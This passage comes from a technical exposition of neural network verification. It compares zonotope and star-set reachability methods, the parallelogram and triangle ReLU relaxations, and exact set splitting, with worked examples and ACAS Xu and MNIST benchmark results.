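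The path can be long, because the usual rules for choosing the next corner, including randomised ones, all have bad cases. Until recently, a better rule might still have guaranteed a short path. A second OpenAI result of 24 November ruled this out for methods that walk from one exact corner to the next. It disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture by constructing polytopes in which even the shortest route between some pairs of corners is longer than any polynomial in the number of facets.

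Huiberts considers the practical relevance limited. The smallest polytope in the construction has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, and real simplex programs deviate from the exact corners, for instance by shifting the constraints slightly. Huiberts and co-workers had already shown that simplex methods with such shifts run in polynomial time.

Verifiers can also save simplex steps with warm starts, which begin a new problem from the answer to an old one. All the linear programs for one set share a predicate and differ only in w, so the best corner for one unit is an allowed starting corner for the next. On the triangle, maximising z₁ ends at (1, 1), where z₂ = α₁ − α₂ is 0. One step to (1, −1) then brings z₂ to its maximum, 2.

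When the verifier cuts a set, it adds an inequality that may exclude the old corner. The old multipliers remain valid, with a zero for the new inequality, so the dual simplex method can continue from them. Interior-point methods gain much less from earlier answers. The previous answer lies on the boundary of the polytope, but these methods move through the inside and work best when they start well away from the boundary.

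Even a single simplex step takes more computation than the zonotope formula. In the textbook version, a step updates a table with one row for each inequality and one column for each coefficient. With five coefficients and 60 inequalities (ten for the input box and 50 from cuts), the table has about 300 entries, whereas the formula needs five numbers to bound the same unit.

Graphics processors (GPUs) widen the gap because they are fast at applying the same operation to many numbers at once. The zonotope formula consists of absolute values and row sums, so a GPU can apply it to every unit of many sets together. Simplex steps have to run one after another, because each depends on the corner the previous step reached. Running many small linear programs in parallel has limited benefit, since some need far fewer steps than others and finish early. GPUs are better suited to methods that only multiply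 vectors by C and its transpose, but these approach the optimum gradually, so a verifier has to run them for a long time or accept a looser bound.

### Where the formula stops

The formula for zonotopes relies on v·x being linear. Other questions about a zonotope can be very hard to answer, even though its description is short.

How far a zonotope reaches from the origin depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the largest absolute coordinate, the answer is the largest absolute value among the unit bounds. If it is the sum of absolute coordinates, the verifier can use the fact that this sum is the largest value of s·x over all vectors s whose entries are 1 or −1. The formula quickly gives the maximum of s·x over the zonotope for each s, but there are 2ⁿ such vectors for n coordinates.

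For ordinary Euclidean distance, some corner is farthest away, so one can find the maximum by checking every corner. According to Froese and colleagues, the number of corners can grow in proportion to mⁿ⁻¹ for m generators in n dimensions. With 50 generators in five dimensions, there can be 463,052 corners. They also report that several papers from 2026 independently proved the problem W[1]-hard in the number of dimensions, the same kind of hardness they found for networks with one hidden layer. The Euclidean result is one case of a theorem that covers a range of norms.

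Deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another is hard too. A single linear program can test whether one point belongs to a zonotope, but for containment the direct method has to test every corner of the inner one. The formula helps to explain the difficulty. Let both centres be at the origin, with generators a₁, a₂, … for the inner zonotope and b₁, b₂, … for the outer. The first lies inside the second exactly when it reaches no farther in any direction:

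|v·a₁| + |v·a₂| + … ≤ |v·b₁| + |v·b₂| + … for every v.

Checking one direction is easy, but there are infinitely many. Since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), the left side minus the right side is the output of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and input v. Containment fails exactly when this network gives a positive output for some v. Froese and colleagues use this link to show that deciding whether containment fails, already known to be NP-hard, is also W[1]-hard in the number of dimensions.

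For a small case, compare the diamond of hidden values with the square whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. The network is

|v₁ + v₂| + |v₁ − v₂| − |v₁| − |v₂|.

At v = (1, 0) its output is 1 + 1 − 1 − 0 = 1, so the diamond sticks out of the square in that direction, as its corner at (2, 0) shows.

Froese and colleagues also concluded that listing corners is essentially the best possible method for these problems, because the exponent in any algorithm's running time must grow in proportion to the dimension. That conclusion assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time. An algorithm published in October 2026 refuted the hypothesis, so their conclusion is no longer supported, and substantially faster methods may exist.

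The NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness results still hold, because their proofs translate other hard problems and do not use the hypothesis. The hypothesis had provided one argument that W[1]-hard problems need a growing exponent, and that argument no longer holds. P versus NP remains open. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, expects that no version of the new algorithm will beat the search method that practical SAT solvers already use.

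### ReLU programs

The hard problem closest to a verifier's work is what Jordan and colleagues call a ReLU program:

minimise p·z + q·ReLU(z) over all z in a given set,

where p and q are fixed vectors. Over a box, each coordinate is a separate problem, and the only candidates are the two ends of its interval and zero if the interval contains it. Over a zonotope, Jordan and colleagues show that a ReLU program is equivalent to verifying a network with one hidden layer, and therefore NP-hard. They left open whether it is still hard when the generator matrix is square and invertible.

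Finding the small network's largest output is a ReLU program of this kind. We minimise −ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) over the diamond, so p = (0, 0) and q = (−1, −1).

A fast exact method exists in two dimensions. ReLU is linear within each quadrant, so the minimum and maximum each occur at a corner of the zonotope, at a point where its boundary crosses an axis, or at the origin. A two-dimensional zonotope with m generators has at most 2m corners, and a computer can find all the candidates in time proportional to m log m. The diamond's four corners lie on the axes, so there are five candidates including the origin. The network's output is 2 at (2, 0) and (0, 2), and 0 at the other three. Its maximum is therefore 2, which confirms that the small network is safe.

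As a compromise for wider layers, Jordan and colleagues divide the units into groups, often pairs, and solve the ReLU program for each group separately. The rows of c and G for a pair define a two-dimensional zonotope, so the fast method applies. Adding the groups' minima gives a valid lower bound, because the sum of the minima cannot exceed the minimum of the sum. Using groups of one unit is the same as replacing the zonotope with a box, which would raise the bound on the small network's output from 2 to 4.

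Their verifier, ZonoDual, extends this to deep networks using weak duality. It makes two copies of each vector of hidden values, one as the output of the previous layer and one as the input to the next ReLU step. It then drops the constraint that the copies be equal and adds a penalty to the quantity being minimised, which is the dot product of their difference and a vector of multipliers. The penalty is zero when the copies agree, so for any multipliers the relaxed minimum is at most the true one and gives a safe lower bound. The relaxed problem also splits into one small problem per layer. The first is linear and has a closed formula, and the others are ReLU programs. To raise the bound, ZonoDual repeatedly adjusts the multipliers in the direction of the remaining difference between the copies.

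Earlier methods of this kind confined the second copy to a box. In the small network, minimising −y with a box and both multipliers set to zero gives a lower bound of −4, so y is at most 4. Setting both multipliers to −½ reduces this limit to 3. The first problem is then to minimise −½(z₁ + z₂) = −x₁ over the inputs, which gives −1. The second is to minimise −ReLU(z) + ½z for each hidden unit, with z between −2 and 2, which gives −1 twice, for a total of −3. No other multipliers give a tighter bound, so this method cannot rule out an output of 2.5 with a box. If the second copy must lie in the diamond instead, zero multipliers already give −2, the exact answer.

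Jordan and colleagues tested ZonoDual on image classifiers trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). It produced tighter bounds in less time than the standard linear-programming relaxation, which replaces each ReLU with linear inequalities. ZonoDual only computes bounds, so when they are too loose to decide a property, another program has to split the problem and run ZonoDual on each part.

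## Passing a set through ReLU units without splitting it

Let z be the input of a ReLU unit and h its output, and suppose that z ranges from l to u over the current set. The unit is stable if l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, and neither format needs to approximate it. The verifier leaves the set unchanged if l ≥ 0, and if u ≤ 0, it sets the unit's entry in the centre and its row of the generator matrix to zero.

An unstable unit has a negative l and a positive u, so its graph bends at zero. In either format, a unit's value is a constant plus a weighted sum of coefficients, which cannot represent this bend. Splitting the set at the bend is exact, but each split can double the number of sets. To keep a single set, the verifier can let h take any value in a region that covers the whole graph. That region is a parallelogram for a zonotope and a triangle for a star set.

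### The parallelogram

According to Albarghouthi, *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) was the first work to use zonotopes on neural networks. Its verifier cut the zonotope at zero, applied ReLU to each part, and joined the two results into one zonotope. Part of a zonotope is usually not a zonotope, so enclosing each part in one added points even before the join. In the paper's worked example, the final set contained negative values for a ReLU output.

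Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, judged the joining step slow and imprecise. Their verifier, DeepZ, replaces it with a formula for each unit. The formula covers the ReLU's graph with a slanted band whose lower and upper sides have the same slope λ.

The graph consists of two line segments with ends at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so a band that contains these three points contains the whole graph. At them, h − λz equals −λl, 0 and u(1 − λ). For slopes between 0 and 1, none of these values is negative. The lower side of the band therefore passes through the origin, and the vertical height of the band is the larger of −λl and u(1 − λ). As λ increases, −λl rises and u(1 − λ) falls, so the height is smallest when they are equal, which gives

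λ = u/(u − l) and λz ≤ h ≤ λ(z − l).

With vertical ends at z = l and z = u, the band is a parallelogram. To store it, the verifier writes

h = λz + μ + μβ, where μ = −ul/(2(u − l))

and β is a new coefficient between −1 and 1. The term λz keeps the unit's old coefficients, scaled by λ, so h still depends on the network's inputs. The term μβ adds one generator, with μ in the unit's position and zeros elsewhere. For example, if z ranges from −1 to 1, then λ = ½, μ = ¼ and h = ½z + ¼ + ¼β. The time per unit is proportional to the number of generators.

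The parallelogram has width u − l and height −λl, so its area is −ul. Singh and colleagues proved that this is the smallest area possible for a region of this kind. A slope of zero gives the box 0 ≤ h ≤ u, with area u(u − l). For a unit that ranges from −2 to 2, the box has area 8 and the smallest parallelogram has area 4.

But the shape with the smallest area is not always the best choice. Albarghouthi points out that the box excludes the negative values of h, down to λl, that the parallelogram includes. Singh and colleagues also considered minimising the volume of the whole zonotope, but rejected this as needing too much computation. It would also have prevented the verifier from handling each unit separately.

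### The triangle

The smallest convex region that covers the graph is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Three inequalities describe it:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ λ(z − l).

The slope λ is again u/(u − l), so the triangle's top edge is also the parallelogram's top side. The triangle has base −l and height u, so its area is −ul/2, half that of the parallelogram. No triangle is a zonotope, so a zonotope relaxation cannot be this tight.

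Tran and colleagues use this triangle in the over-approximating version of their 2019 star-set method. They introduce a new coefficient αₘ₊₁ that stands for h itself. The verifier writes zeros in the unit's old entry and row, adds a generator with a 1 in the unit's position, and extends the predicate. If cᵢ is the unit's entry in the centre and g is its row of G, then z = cᵢ + g·α, and the three new inequalities are

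−αₘ₊₁ ≤ 0,

g·α − αₘ₊₁ ≤ −cᵢ,

αₘ₊₁ − λ(g·α) ≤ λ(cᵢ − l).

The constant on the right of the third inequality, d₃, appears to be misprinted in Tran and colleagues' algorithm. They print it as ul(1 − cᵢ)/(u − l), but their own rule for the triangle gives u(cᵢ − l)/(u − l), and Albarghouthi's textbook has the same upper edge. For a unit with cᵢ = 0 that ranges from −2 to 2, the correct constant is 1 and the printed one is −1. With −1, the third inequality becomes h ≤ ½z − 1. Since h ≥ 0 and z ≤ 2, this is possible only if z = 2 and h = 0, which contradicts h ≥ z. The set would therefore be empty, and a verifier that followed the printed formula would report any property as proved.

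With the correct constant, the new inequalities don't exclude any of the old coefficient vectors, because for every z between l and u there is some h that puts (z, h) in the triangle. The ranges of the other units in the layer therefore stay the same, so the verifier can compute all the ranges before it handles the first unit.

Each unstable unit adds one coefficient and three inequalities to the star set. If all 300 units of an ACAS Xu network were unstable, the final star set would have 305 coefficients and 910 inequalities, including the ten for the input box. A zonotope would have 305 generators and no inequalities beyond the fixed interval for each coefficient.

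The star set also needs l and u to form each triangle, and solving linear programs gives the tightest values. In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) estimate that at 0.01 seconds per linear program, finding the range of every value in a 224 by 224 by 32 array in a large image network would take about 10 hours.

Looser bounds are also safe, since a triangle built on a wider interval still covers the graph. If the verifier used −3 and 3 for a unit that ranges from −2 to 2, the triangle's area would grow from 2 to 4.5. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes the "relaxed star" method of the verifier NNV, in which a parameter sets how much of the work goes to linear programs and how much to faster but looser estimates. Setting the parameter to zero gives the ordinary triangle method.

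### The small network

Both hidden units of the small network have inputs between −2 and 2, so λ and μ are both ½. With a zonotope, the hidden outputs become

h₁ = ½(α₁ + α₂) + ½ + ½α₃,

h₂ = ½(α₁ − α₂) + ½ + ½α₄,

and their sum is

y = 1 + α₁ + ½α₃ + ½α₄.

The absolute values of the generators add up to 2, so y ranges from −1 to 3.

With a star set, h₁ = α₃ and h₂ = α₄, so y = α₃ + α₄. The predicate keeps the input bounds and adds

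α₃ ≥ 0, α₃ ≥ α₁ + α₂, α₃ ≤ ½(α₁ + α₂) + 1,

α₄ ≥ 0, α₄ ≥ α₁ − α₂, α₄ ≤ ½(α₁ − α₂) + 1.

Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ α₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The coefficients α = (1, 0, 1.5, 1.5) satisfy every inequality and give y = 3. The minimum is 0, so the star set gives y the range [0, 3].

The true range is [0, 2]. Both results improve on the upper bound of 4 from interval arithmetic, but both still include unsafe outputs (2.5 or more), so neither proves the network safe.

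The zonotope's lower bound of −1 comes from inputs where both units are off. At x = (−1, 0), z₁ and z₂ are both −1, and the lower side of the parallelogram allows each output to be −½. The star set excludes these values because it requires h ≥ 0.

The upper bound of 3 comes from the edge that the parallelogram and the triangle share. At x = (1, 0), both units receive 1 and should return 1, but the edge allows each of them to return 1.5. The point (1, 1.5) is in the triangle because it lies three quarters of the way from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), which are both real input-output pairs of the unit.

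At the hidden layer, both methods add points to the true set. The true set of pairs (h₁, h₂) is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) and area 2. The star set covers a pentagon of area 3.5, which is the square with both coordinates between 0 and 2, minus the corner where h₁ + h₂ exceeds 3. The zonotope covers an octagon of area 7, made up of the same pentagon and an equal area where at least one output is negative.

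No other convex regions for the individual units would bring the upper bound below 3. Any convex region that covers a unit's graph must contain the triangle, so a verifier that relaxes each unit separately has to allow the same point. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, call this limitation the single-neuron convex barrier.

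Considering both units together would solve the problem here, because h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 holds for every input, and adding this inequality to the predicate would lower the upper bound of y to 2. However, Mao and colleagues prove that convex relaxations of several units at once are also incomplete for ReLU networks in general. Such relaxations can become complete if the verifier first adds suitable ReLU units to the network or divides the input region into smaller polytopes.

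A smaller input region already helps. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use a network with the same weights, but with both inputs between 0 and 1. Then z₁ ranges from 0 to 2 and is stable, and only z₂, which ranges from −1 to 1, needs a parallelogram. The formula gives

y = 1.25 + 0.75α₁ + 0.25α₂ + 0.25α₃,

which ranges from 0 to 2.5. Athavale and colleagues print an upper bound of 3, because their example gives the new generator twice the necessary size. Their result is still a valid over-approximation.

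### How the error grows with depth

In a deeper network, the extra points affect the bounds of the next layer. Suppose the small network had one more unit, with output ReLU(y − 2). The true value of y never exceeds 2, so this unit always outputs 0. A star set bounds the unit's input by [−2, 1], so the verifier treats the unit as unstable and allows any output from 0 to 1. A zonotope bounds the input by [−3, 1] and the output by [−0.75, 1]. The parallelogram now has an area of 3 and the triangle an area of 1. This ratio is larger than the first layer's ratio of 2 because the zonotope also started from a wider range.

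The same thing can happen at every later layer. Wider ranges make more units look unstable, and each such unit adds its own error. In a zonotope, every error has a separate coefficient, so the errors of two units cannot cancel and their absolute values add up in the bounds. In a star set, the inequalities rule out some combinations of errors, but the triangles still grow with the ranges.

The error a single unit adds depends on where zero falls in its range. Both regions are furthest above the graph at z = 0, by −ul/(u − l). This gap is 1 for a range from −2 to 2, but only about 0.1 for a range of the same length from −0.1 to 3.9. A verifier can therefore over-approximate some units with little error, but not others. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, which can store the bent graph exactly. It reports that using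 the triangle for every unstable unit tends to make the later sets too large, and it uses a score based on the triangle's area to choose which units to over-approximate.

Larger input regions have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on a network with 34,688 hidden units, trained to resist small changes to images of handwritten digits. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1, DeepZ proved 97% of the robustness properties, in an average of 5 seconds. It proved 79% at 0.2 and only 37% at 0.3, where the average time rose to 17 seconds. They attribute the longer times to the larger number of unstable units, each of which adds a generator. Some of the properties DeepZ failed to prove may be false, since a network is less likely to be robust to larger changes.

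Even so, DeepZ could handle networks far larger than the ACAS Xu networks. It proved 97% of the properties at 0.1 on a network with 88,500 hidden units, taking 133 seconds on average. It was also faster and more precise than the joining method of Gehr and colleagues on a much smaller network, with 610 hidden units.

### The 2019 comparison and a later check

Tran and colleagues compared the two formats on 17 ACAS Xu cases in which the property holds. They also tested a method based on DeepPoly, a verifier that uses only two of the triangle's three inequalities, h ≥ 0 and h ≤ λ(z − l). For a range from −2 to 2, these two inequalities leave a region of area 4, the same as the parallelogram's. The following numbers of proofs are recounted from their table of results.

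| Method | Property 1 (1 case) | Property 2 (5 cases) | Property 3 (11 cases) | Total (17 cases) | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0.05–0.10 |
| Two inequalities | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 5.3–6.4 |
| Single star set | 1 | 2 | 11 | 14 | 5.5–7.5, once 13.8 |

The star set was clearly the most precise, and the zonotope was roughly a hundred times faster. Tran and colleagues attribute the zonotope's speed to its use of a formula for each unit's range, where the other two methods solved linear programs. All three ran on one processor core in the same tool. Tran and colleagues had rewritten the zonotope and two-inequality methods for that tool, so the times apply to these versions and not to the original programs. For comparison, Reluplex took between 42 seconds and about 100 minutes per case.

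The property 1 case was easy. Bak and colleagues point out that this property is violated only if the "clear of conflict" score exceeds 1,500, and that on this network the score is always below 1. Even a very loose set can therefore prove the property. The five cases of property 2 distinguish the methods better. The star set proved two of them, while the zonotope and the two-inequality method proved none.

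Tran and colleagues also measured robustness on five classifiers of handwritten digits. For a single image of the digit 1, they searched, to within 0.0001, for the largest change per pixel at which each method could still prove the classification correct.

| Hidden layers | ReLU units | Zonotope | Two inequalities | Single star set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 | 0.0046 | 0.0046 | 0.0048 |
| 5 | 250 | 0.0087 | 0.0095 | 0.0101 |
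| 2 | 1,000 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 | 0.0089 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 |

On the networks with one hidden layer, all three methods gave the same result because they start from the same exact ranges for the hidden units and there is no second hidden layer in which the errors could grow. On the deeper networks, the star set's result was between 4% and 24% larger than the zonotope's. The star set can be compared with an exact method only on the network with 140 units. There, the exact method proved robustness up to at least 0.0058, about a fifth more than the star set's 0.0048.

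Tran, Bak and co-workers reported in 2020 that, on convolutional networks, star-based sets were more precise and faster than the methods of DeepZ and DeepPoly. The hundredfold speed advantage that zonotopes had in 2019 therefore does not hold for every network and input region.

The 14 proofs out of 17 also make the single star set look better than it is. Bak and colleagues ran it on all 180 combinations of properties 1 to 4 with the 45 ACAS Xu networks, and it verified only 68. No over-approximation could have verified all 180, because the property is false in some of them. The results of the 2026 competition imply that the property holds in 135, so the star set proved about half of the true instances. Bak and colleagues did not run the zonotope methods on these instances, but they expected them to do poorly because their error is strictly larger.

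The 68 instances were also easy for the exact method that Bak and colleagues had developed. The largest difference in time was on property 3 for one network, which took 3.1 seconds with the exact method and 1.2 seconds with the single star set. They concluded that over-approximating with one set brings little benefit on ACAS Xu. But these networks have only five inputs, while the digit classifiers have 784. On four of the five classifiers, the exact method of 2019 exceeded its one-hour limit, and all three over-approximations produced a result.

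## Splitting a set at a ReLU unit to get an exact answer

Both the parallelogram and the triangle give an upper bound of 3 on the small network's output, but the true maximum is 2. Splitting the set wherever an unstable unit's input is zero removes this error, because ReLU is affine on each part.

### Cutting a star set

Suppose the verifier wants to keep only those points of a star set ⟨c, G, P⟩ that satisfy Hx ≤ g, where H is a row of n numbers and g is a single number. Every point has the form c + Gα, so the condition becomes H(c + Gα) ≤ g, or

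(HG)α ≤ g − Hc.

This is one linear inequality on the coefficients. The verifier adds it to the predicate as a new row and leaves c and G unchanged. The result is exact because α satisfies the new row if and only if the point c + Gα lies in the half-space.

In the small network, z₁ = α₁ + α₂. To keep the part with z₁ ≥ 0, we write the condition as −z₁ ≤ 0, so H = (−1, 0) and g = 0. The new row is −α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0. When we cut at zᵢ = 0, HG is row i of G, possibly negated, so the verifier computes almost nothing.

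A bias in the layer can make the right-hand side of the new constraint nonzero. *Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR* (Link, 2025) gives an example where z₁ = 1 + 2α₁ + α₂, so keeping z₁ ≥ 0 adds the constraint −2α₁ − α₂ ≤ 1.

A zonotope generally cannot represent the result of a cut. The part of the diamond with z₁ ≥ 0 is a triangle with corners (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), and no triangle is a zonotope. In terms of the coefficients, the new row links α₁ to α₂, but a zonotope can only bound each coefficient separately. *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) lists this problem with intersections and the symmetry of zonotopes as basic limits of the format.

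Some cuts still leave a zonotope. For example, cutting the input square at x₁ ≥ 0 constrains only α₁, so the verifier can shorten that coefficient's interval to [0, 1]. Such cuts are rare once an affine layer has mixed the inputs. For other cuts, the verifier can shrink the coefficients' intervals as far as the new constraint allows, which is called contraction, and accept some extra points. It can also store the cut exactly by adding one generator and one equation on the coefficients, as *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* (2020) shows, but then the simple formula for a unit's range no longer gives exact bounds.

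### The algorithm, one unit at a time

The exact algorithm of Tran and colleagues relies on these cuts. In the version that Bak and colleagues describe, the verifier keeps a waiting list of star sets and notes which layer and unit each has reached. It takes a set from the list and does the following:

1. At the start of a layer, apply the affine map to the centre and generators.
2. Find out whether the next unit's input can be negative, positive or both.
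3. If it is never negative, leave the set alone. If it is never positive, replace the unit's entry in the centre and its row of G with zeros.
4. If the unit is unstable, copy the set. Add z ≥ 0 to the predicate of the original and z ≤ 0 to the predicate of the copy. Then set the unit to zero in the copy, and put both sets on the waiting list.
5. After the last layer, add the inequalities of the unsafe region to the predicate. If some α satisfies all of them, the network is unsafe.

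If the list runs out and no set has reached the unsafe region, the network is safe.

In step 4, the verifier must add the inequality before it sets the unit to zero, because the old row of G expresses z in terms of α. Both parts include the points with z = 0, which is harmless because ReLU returns 0 for them in both. Tran and colleagues write the negative part with a strict inequality, z < 0, but a predicate of the form Cα ≤ d allows only non-strict inequalities.

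The union of the final sets is the exact reachable set because no step at any unit adds or loses a point. The two parts of a split set together contain all its points. ReLU is affine on each part, and star sets can represent both the cuts and the affine images exactly.

Tran and colleagues' pseudocode computes every unit's range once, at the start of a layer, and uses the same ranges for all the parts, which can create empty sets. Suppose that z₁ ranges from −2 to 2 and z₂ = z₁ + 1. On the part with z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ is at least 1, but its old range of −1 to 3 still makes it look unstable, so the pseudocode splits the part again and creates an empty piece with z₂ ≤ 0. Bak and colleagues check the sign again on each part, which avoids the problem but requires solving more linear programs.

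The method also works for other piecewise linear activation functions. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) applies it to several, including the hard tanh, which is constant at both ends and linear in between. A hard tanh unit can split a set into three parts.

### The four cells of the small network

Both hidden units of the small network are unstable, so the verifier first cuts the diamond at z₁ = 0. On each half, z₂ still ranges from −2 to 2, so the verifier cuts both halves at z₂ = 0. This gives four sets, one for each on/off combination of the two units. Since α₁ = x₁ and α₂ = x₂, each set corresponds to a cell of the input square.

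| Units on | Cell of the input square | Output y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | \|x₂\| ≤ x₁ | 2x₁ | 0 to 2 |
| First only | x₂ ≥ \|x₁\| | x₁ + x₂ | 0 to 2 |
| Second only | x₂ ≤ −\|x₁\| | x₁ − x₂ | 0 to 2 |
| Neither | x₁ ≤ −\|x₂\| | 0 | 0 |

The cell where both units are on is the triangle met earlier. The other three are the same triangle rotated by quarter turns.

The union of the four ranges is [0, 2], the exact answer. No output reaches 2.5, so the network is safe. The proof uses four sets instead of one, but each still has only two coefficients, whereas the single star set with triangle relaxations had four.

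Splitting also proves the requirement in Link's example that −h₁ + 2h₂ must not exceed 3 for the two ReLU outputs h₁ and h₂. The true maximum is 2, but the triangle over-approximation gives a maximum of 4.5, at α₁ = −1 and α₂ = 1, so it cannot prove the requirement.

### How many sets there can be

Each unstable unit can double the number of sets, so a network with N units can produce up to 2ᴺ of them. Each set stays small because a cut adds one inequality and no coefficients. For the third ACAS Xu property, a final set has five coefficients and at most 314 inequalities: ten for the input box, 300 from cuts and four for the unsafe region.

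With few inputs, geometry keeps the number of sets well below 2ᴺ. Each unit in the first layer of an ACAS Xu network divides the five-dimensional input space along one flat boundary. Fifty such boundaries create at most

C(50, 0) + C(50, 1) + … + C(50, 5) = 2,369,936

cells, whereas 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵. Later layers divide these cells further.

With more inputs, the worst case is exponential. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that, for networks with L layers of n units and at least n/3 inputs, the largest possible number of cells grows at least in proportion to 2^(2Ln/3). But such networks are unusual. According to *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), when weights come close to the exponential limit, a small random change to them removes most of the cells. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) finds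 that the number is typically far below the maximum before and throughout training.

Antal and colleagues counted the final sets for ACAS Xu. Depending on the network, there were 88 to 71,930 sets for property 3 and 39,835 to 1,296,311 for property 1. Their program took 5 seconds to compute the 88 sets and about 37 hours to compute the 1.3 million.

The number of non-empty cells depends on the network and the input region, so different programs should agree on it. For property 9, the programs of Bak et al., Tran et al. and Antal et al. all found 338,600 cells. Antal et al. list the property as false, while Bak et al. report it as true. Since the counts match, the disagreement probably comes from how the two groups specified the unsafe outputs.

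Larger input regions contain more cells, so the exact method can take much longer on them. Property 7 covers its network's entire input space, and Bak and colleagues' program went through hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation. Antal and colleagues also tested a sonar signal classifier, allowing small changes to each test input. For one input, the exact method took 0.1 seconds with changes of up to 0.00001, 0.3 seconds with 0.0001, and almost eight minutes with 0.001, and it timed out with 0.01.

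Image classifiers usually have too many cells to enumerate. Bak and colleagues verified some networks with thousands of units and hundreds of inputs when the changes were small enough, but they consider enumeration the wrong approach for such networks. In 2026, *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* still described NNV's exact method as often infeasible for high-dimensional inputs or very large networks.

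A verifier can avoid listing the sets by using a hybrid zonotope. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) explains that this format adds coefficients that can only be −1 or 1, and equations that link the coefficients. With k of these two-valued coefficients, one hybrid zonotope can represent a union of up to 2ᵏ parts. Its size grows only linearly with the number of unstable units, according to *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*. Checking the result is still hard because it requires solving a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be integers. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) reports that for this reason the format so far works only for small networks.

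### Depth-first and breadth-first search

The verifier can process the sets on the waiting list in any order without changing the answer. Breadth-first search always takes the set that is furthest behind, so all sets advance through the network together. Depth-first search takes the set that is furthest along and follows it to the output before returning to the others.

Suppose outputs of 1.5 or more were unsafe in the small network. A depth-first verifier that tries the positive part first cuts at z₁, then at z₂, and reaches the cell where both units are on. There y = 2x₁ can reach 2, so the verifier stops after two cuts and one check. A breadth-first verifier makes all three cuts before it checks any output. In a deep network, a breadth-first verifier may compute hundreds of thousands of sets before the first one reaches the output.

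Bak and colleagues compared the two orders on their 180 ACAS Xu instances, allowing ten minutes for each. According to the entries in their table, breadth-first search solved 90 instances and depth-first search solved 124. The 34 extra cases are all violations of property 2. Depth-first search found one of these violations in 0.7 seconds, while breadth-first search had not found it after ten minutes.

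When the property holds, the verifier must check every cell, so the search order has little effect on running time. The slowest property 3 case that both orders solved took 578 seconds with breadth-first search and 537 seconds with depth-first search.

Depth-first search also needs less memory. For each cut, the verifier stores at most one set while it processes the other, so it never stores more than 300 waiting sets at a time for an ACAS Xu network. Breadth-first search may have to store every set in a layer at once. Tran and colleagues' method, which works layer by layer, ran out of memory on the 140-unit digit classifier once the allowed changes per pixel became too large.

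### The exact results of 2019

Tran and colleagues ran their exact method on the 17 ACAS Xu cases they used to compare over-approximations. It was about 19 times faster than Reluplex on average, and between 4 and 62 times faster in individual cases. But it used 90 processor cores, and Reluplex did not run in parallel.

For one property 3 case, they also measured how the time depended on the number of cores. Reluplex took 653 seconds.

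| Cores | Exact star-set method (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 790 |
| 10 | 80 |
| 90 | 31 |

On one core, the star-set method was slightly slower than Reluplex. Its advantage in this case came from running on more cores, though it is a strength of the method that cores can process different sets independently. Going from one core to ten made it almost ten times faster, but going from ten to 90 made it only 2.6 times faster. One likely reason is that the early layers have too few sets to keep 90 cores busy.

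These times were soon outdated. In 2020, Bak and colleagues ran the same case on a six-core laptop. Tran and colleagues' tool, NNV, took 2 seconds, and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, took 15.

### Finding every violating input

Splitting never changes what the shared coefficients mean, so the verifier can use them to trace unsafe outputs back to their inputs. Doing this for every final set that reaches the unsafe region gives all the violating inputs.

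An earlier example supposed that outputs of 1 or more were unsafe in the small network, and found a trapezoid of violating inputs in the cell where both units are on. The other cells complete the picture:

- Where only the first unit is on, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 gives a triangle with corners (½, ½), (1, 1) and (0, 1).
- Where only the second is on, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 gives its mirror image, with corners (½, −½), (1, −1) and (0, −1).
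- Where neither is on, the output is 0, so there are no violations.

The trapezoid has area ¾ and each triangle has area ¼, so the violating inputs cover 1.25 of the square's area of 4. No single star set could represent them all, because the region is not convex. The inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) both produce an output of 1, but the point halfway between them produces 0.

Tran and colleagues demonstrated this on an ACAS Xu network with the input box of property 3. The network satisfies property 3, so they wrote another requirement that it would violate. An output was unsafe if the score for "clear of conflict" was at least 15.8 and the score for "strong right" was at most 15.09. Of the 421 output sets, 60 reached the unsafe region, and building the full set of violating inputs from them took 0.99 seconds.

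That time does not include computing the 421 sets. In Tran and colleagues' ACAS Xu tests, computing reachable sets took an average of 95% of the verification time, and checking them took 5%. A verifier that must find every violating input also loses the main benefit of depth-first search, because it cannot stop at the first violation.

Tran and colleagues acknowledge that running the network on random inputs often finds a single violating input faster than computing the full set of them. They suggest using the full set for examples to retrain the network on. As long as the input region stays the same, the verifier can also reuse the output sets to check a new unsafe region without passing anything through the network again.

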